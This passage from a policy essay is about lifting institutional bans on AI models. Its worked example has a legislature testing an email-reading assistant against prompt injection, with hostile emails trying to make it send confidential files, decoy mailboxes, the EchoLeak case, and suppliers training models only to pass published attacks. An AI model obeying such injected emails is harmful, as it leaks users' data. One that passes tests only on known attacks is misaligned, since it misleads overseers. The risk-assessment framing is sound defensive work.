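Good test results can also fail to lift a ban that stems from a disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon excluded Claude over such terms despite having vetted it, and a good test result wouldn't lift the Hong Kong banks' blocks, which also stem from contract terms.

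The change should be hard to undo. The Commerce Department gave little weight to policies that Kaspersky's leaders could rewrite, and a buyer of an AI assistant can apply the same test. A supplier's published promise to delete chats is the weakest protection. A contract with penalties is stronger, and the strongest is for the customer to hold the only encryption keys, because then the supplier can't read the stored chats even if it changes its policy.

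### An example: an assistant that reads email

Suppose a legislature with 4,000 staff has banned an assistant that reads their email and can send messages. Its published reasons are that it doesn't know which companies receive the data and that a hostile email might make the assistant send confidential files to a stranger. The ban covers only this product, so staff may still use an approved chatbot that can't open their mail.

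The legislature sets its conditions for lifting the ban before it sees any results:

1. The supplier lists every company that will handle the data, and the traffic that the legislature and an outside auditor observe matches the list.
2. The contract forbids training on the legislature's data and limits storage to 30 days.
3. The assistant may draft messages but not send them, and ordinary software blocks outside links and images.
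4. Independent testers spend four weeks attacking this exact set-up, adapting as they learn, and fail to get any data out.
5. The legislature decides within six months. If it keeps the ban, it publishes the reason.

The third condition matters most, because testing alone would have to be very extensive. Suppose the legislature expects 50 hostile emails a year and will accept a 5% yearly chance of a serious leak. Each email can then have at most about a 0.1% chance of causing one. To be 95% confident of this, the testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a leak, and a clever attacker could still find an attack they missed. If the assistant can't send anything, an attacker must also find a flaw in the software that blocks sending, as the discoverers of EchoLeak did with Copilot.

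The legislature then runs a 12-week pilot. It asks for 200 volunteers, excluding anyone who handles sealed investigations, and gives the assistant to a random 100 of them. It also creates 20 mailboxes for invented employees and fills them with fake confidential documents, each containing a unique phrase. The testers send their hostile emails only to these mailboxes, so a successful attack exposes no real information.

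The staff pilot can't measure rare leaks. One hundred people using the assistant for 12 weeks amounts to about 23 years of use by one person. If all 4,000 staff used it and had one serious leak a year between them, the pilot would have only about a 0.6% chance of including such a leak. A pilot with no serious leaks is almost no evidence that they are rare, so that evidence has to come from the fake mailboxes.

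The pilot can measure more frequent events. The legislature counts how often the software blocks an attempt to send data out and how often the assistant shows people files they shouldn't have been able to open. It also records how much time staff save and asks both groups anonymously whether they use unapproved AI tools. If the group without the assistant uses them much more, the ban is leading staff to do work in personal accounts, and the legislature should count that as a harm caused by the ban.

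The legislature also decides in advance what will stop the pilot. If any part of a fake document reaches an outsider, the legislature switches the assistant off for everyone the same day. It does the same if the assistant sends a message, even a harmless one, because the limit meant to prevent that has failed. If data go to a company that isn't on the list, the legislature suspends the pilot until the supplier explains why. The House of Representatives, by contrast, has called a chatbot pilot successful without publishing what would have counted as failure.

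If the assistant meets the conditions, the legislature lifts the ban for this set-up only and opens a new review after each major change, defined as a new model, a new company handling the data, or a new power such as sending email. The supplier must give 30 days' notice. The testers rerun their old attacks on the new version and spend two weeks devising new ones.

If the model changes four times a year and each review takes three weeks, staff would lose the assistant for 12 weeks a year unless the supplier keeps the old version running during reviews. The legislature should require this in the contract. Repeated reviews were also a burden for Huawei's inspectors in 2019, when they had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four phone companies. Several legislatures could share the cost of testing if they agreed to use the same set-up.

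### Whether to publish the conditions

Publishing conditions may lead suppliers to work on passing the test and neglect everything else. Huawei's record supports this worry. During 2020 it fixed every vulnerability the centre had reported, but its products showed "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). An AI company could similarly train its model to resist a published list of attacks but leave it vulnerable to others.

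The legislature can reduce this problem by publishing the standard but not the attacks. The supplier then knows that no document may leave the fake mailboxes, but it doesn't know what the hostile emails will contain. Changing the testers periodically would also help. Narrow preparation will still sometimes work, so the legislature should treat a pass as weaker evidence each time a supplier repeats the same test.

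Keeping the conditions secret does more harm, because a supplier can't answer a ban without knowing what would end it. The Department of Homeland Security (2017) gave affected companies a way to respond and start a review, but that didn't tell them what would end the ban. Kaspersky spent the next few years on code reviews and data centres. The US Department of Commerce (2024) then wrote that changes to the company's American business did little unless that business cut its ties with the foreign operations. Had the government made this a condition in 2017, Kaspersky could have decided then whether to separate its American business, sell it, or give up on the US market.

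Tatel's ruling lists features that make a legal restriction less burdensome, including an end date, conditions instead of an absolute bar, and a chance for the affected party to correct the problem. He was deciding whether Congress had punished Kaspersky, and held that Congress could omit these features. They are still useful to an institution that wants to revise its ban in response to evidence.

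An institution that can't publish its full reasons, for example because they come from secret intelligence, can usually still name the kind of change it needs, such as a new owner or a locally run copy. If no test result would change its mind, it should say so. The supplier could then stop paying for irrelevant audits, and a city council would know not to treat the ban as evidence that the assistant failed a security test.
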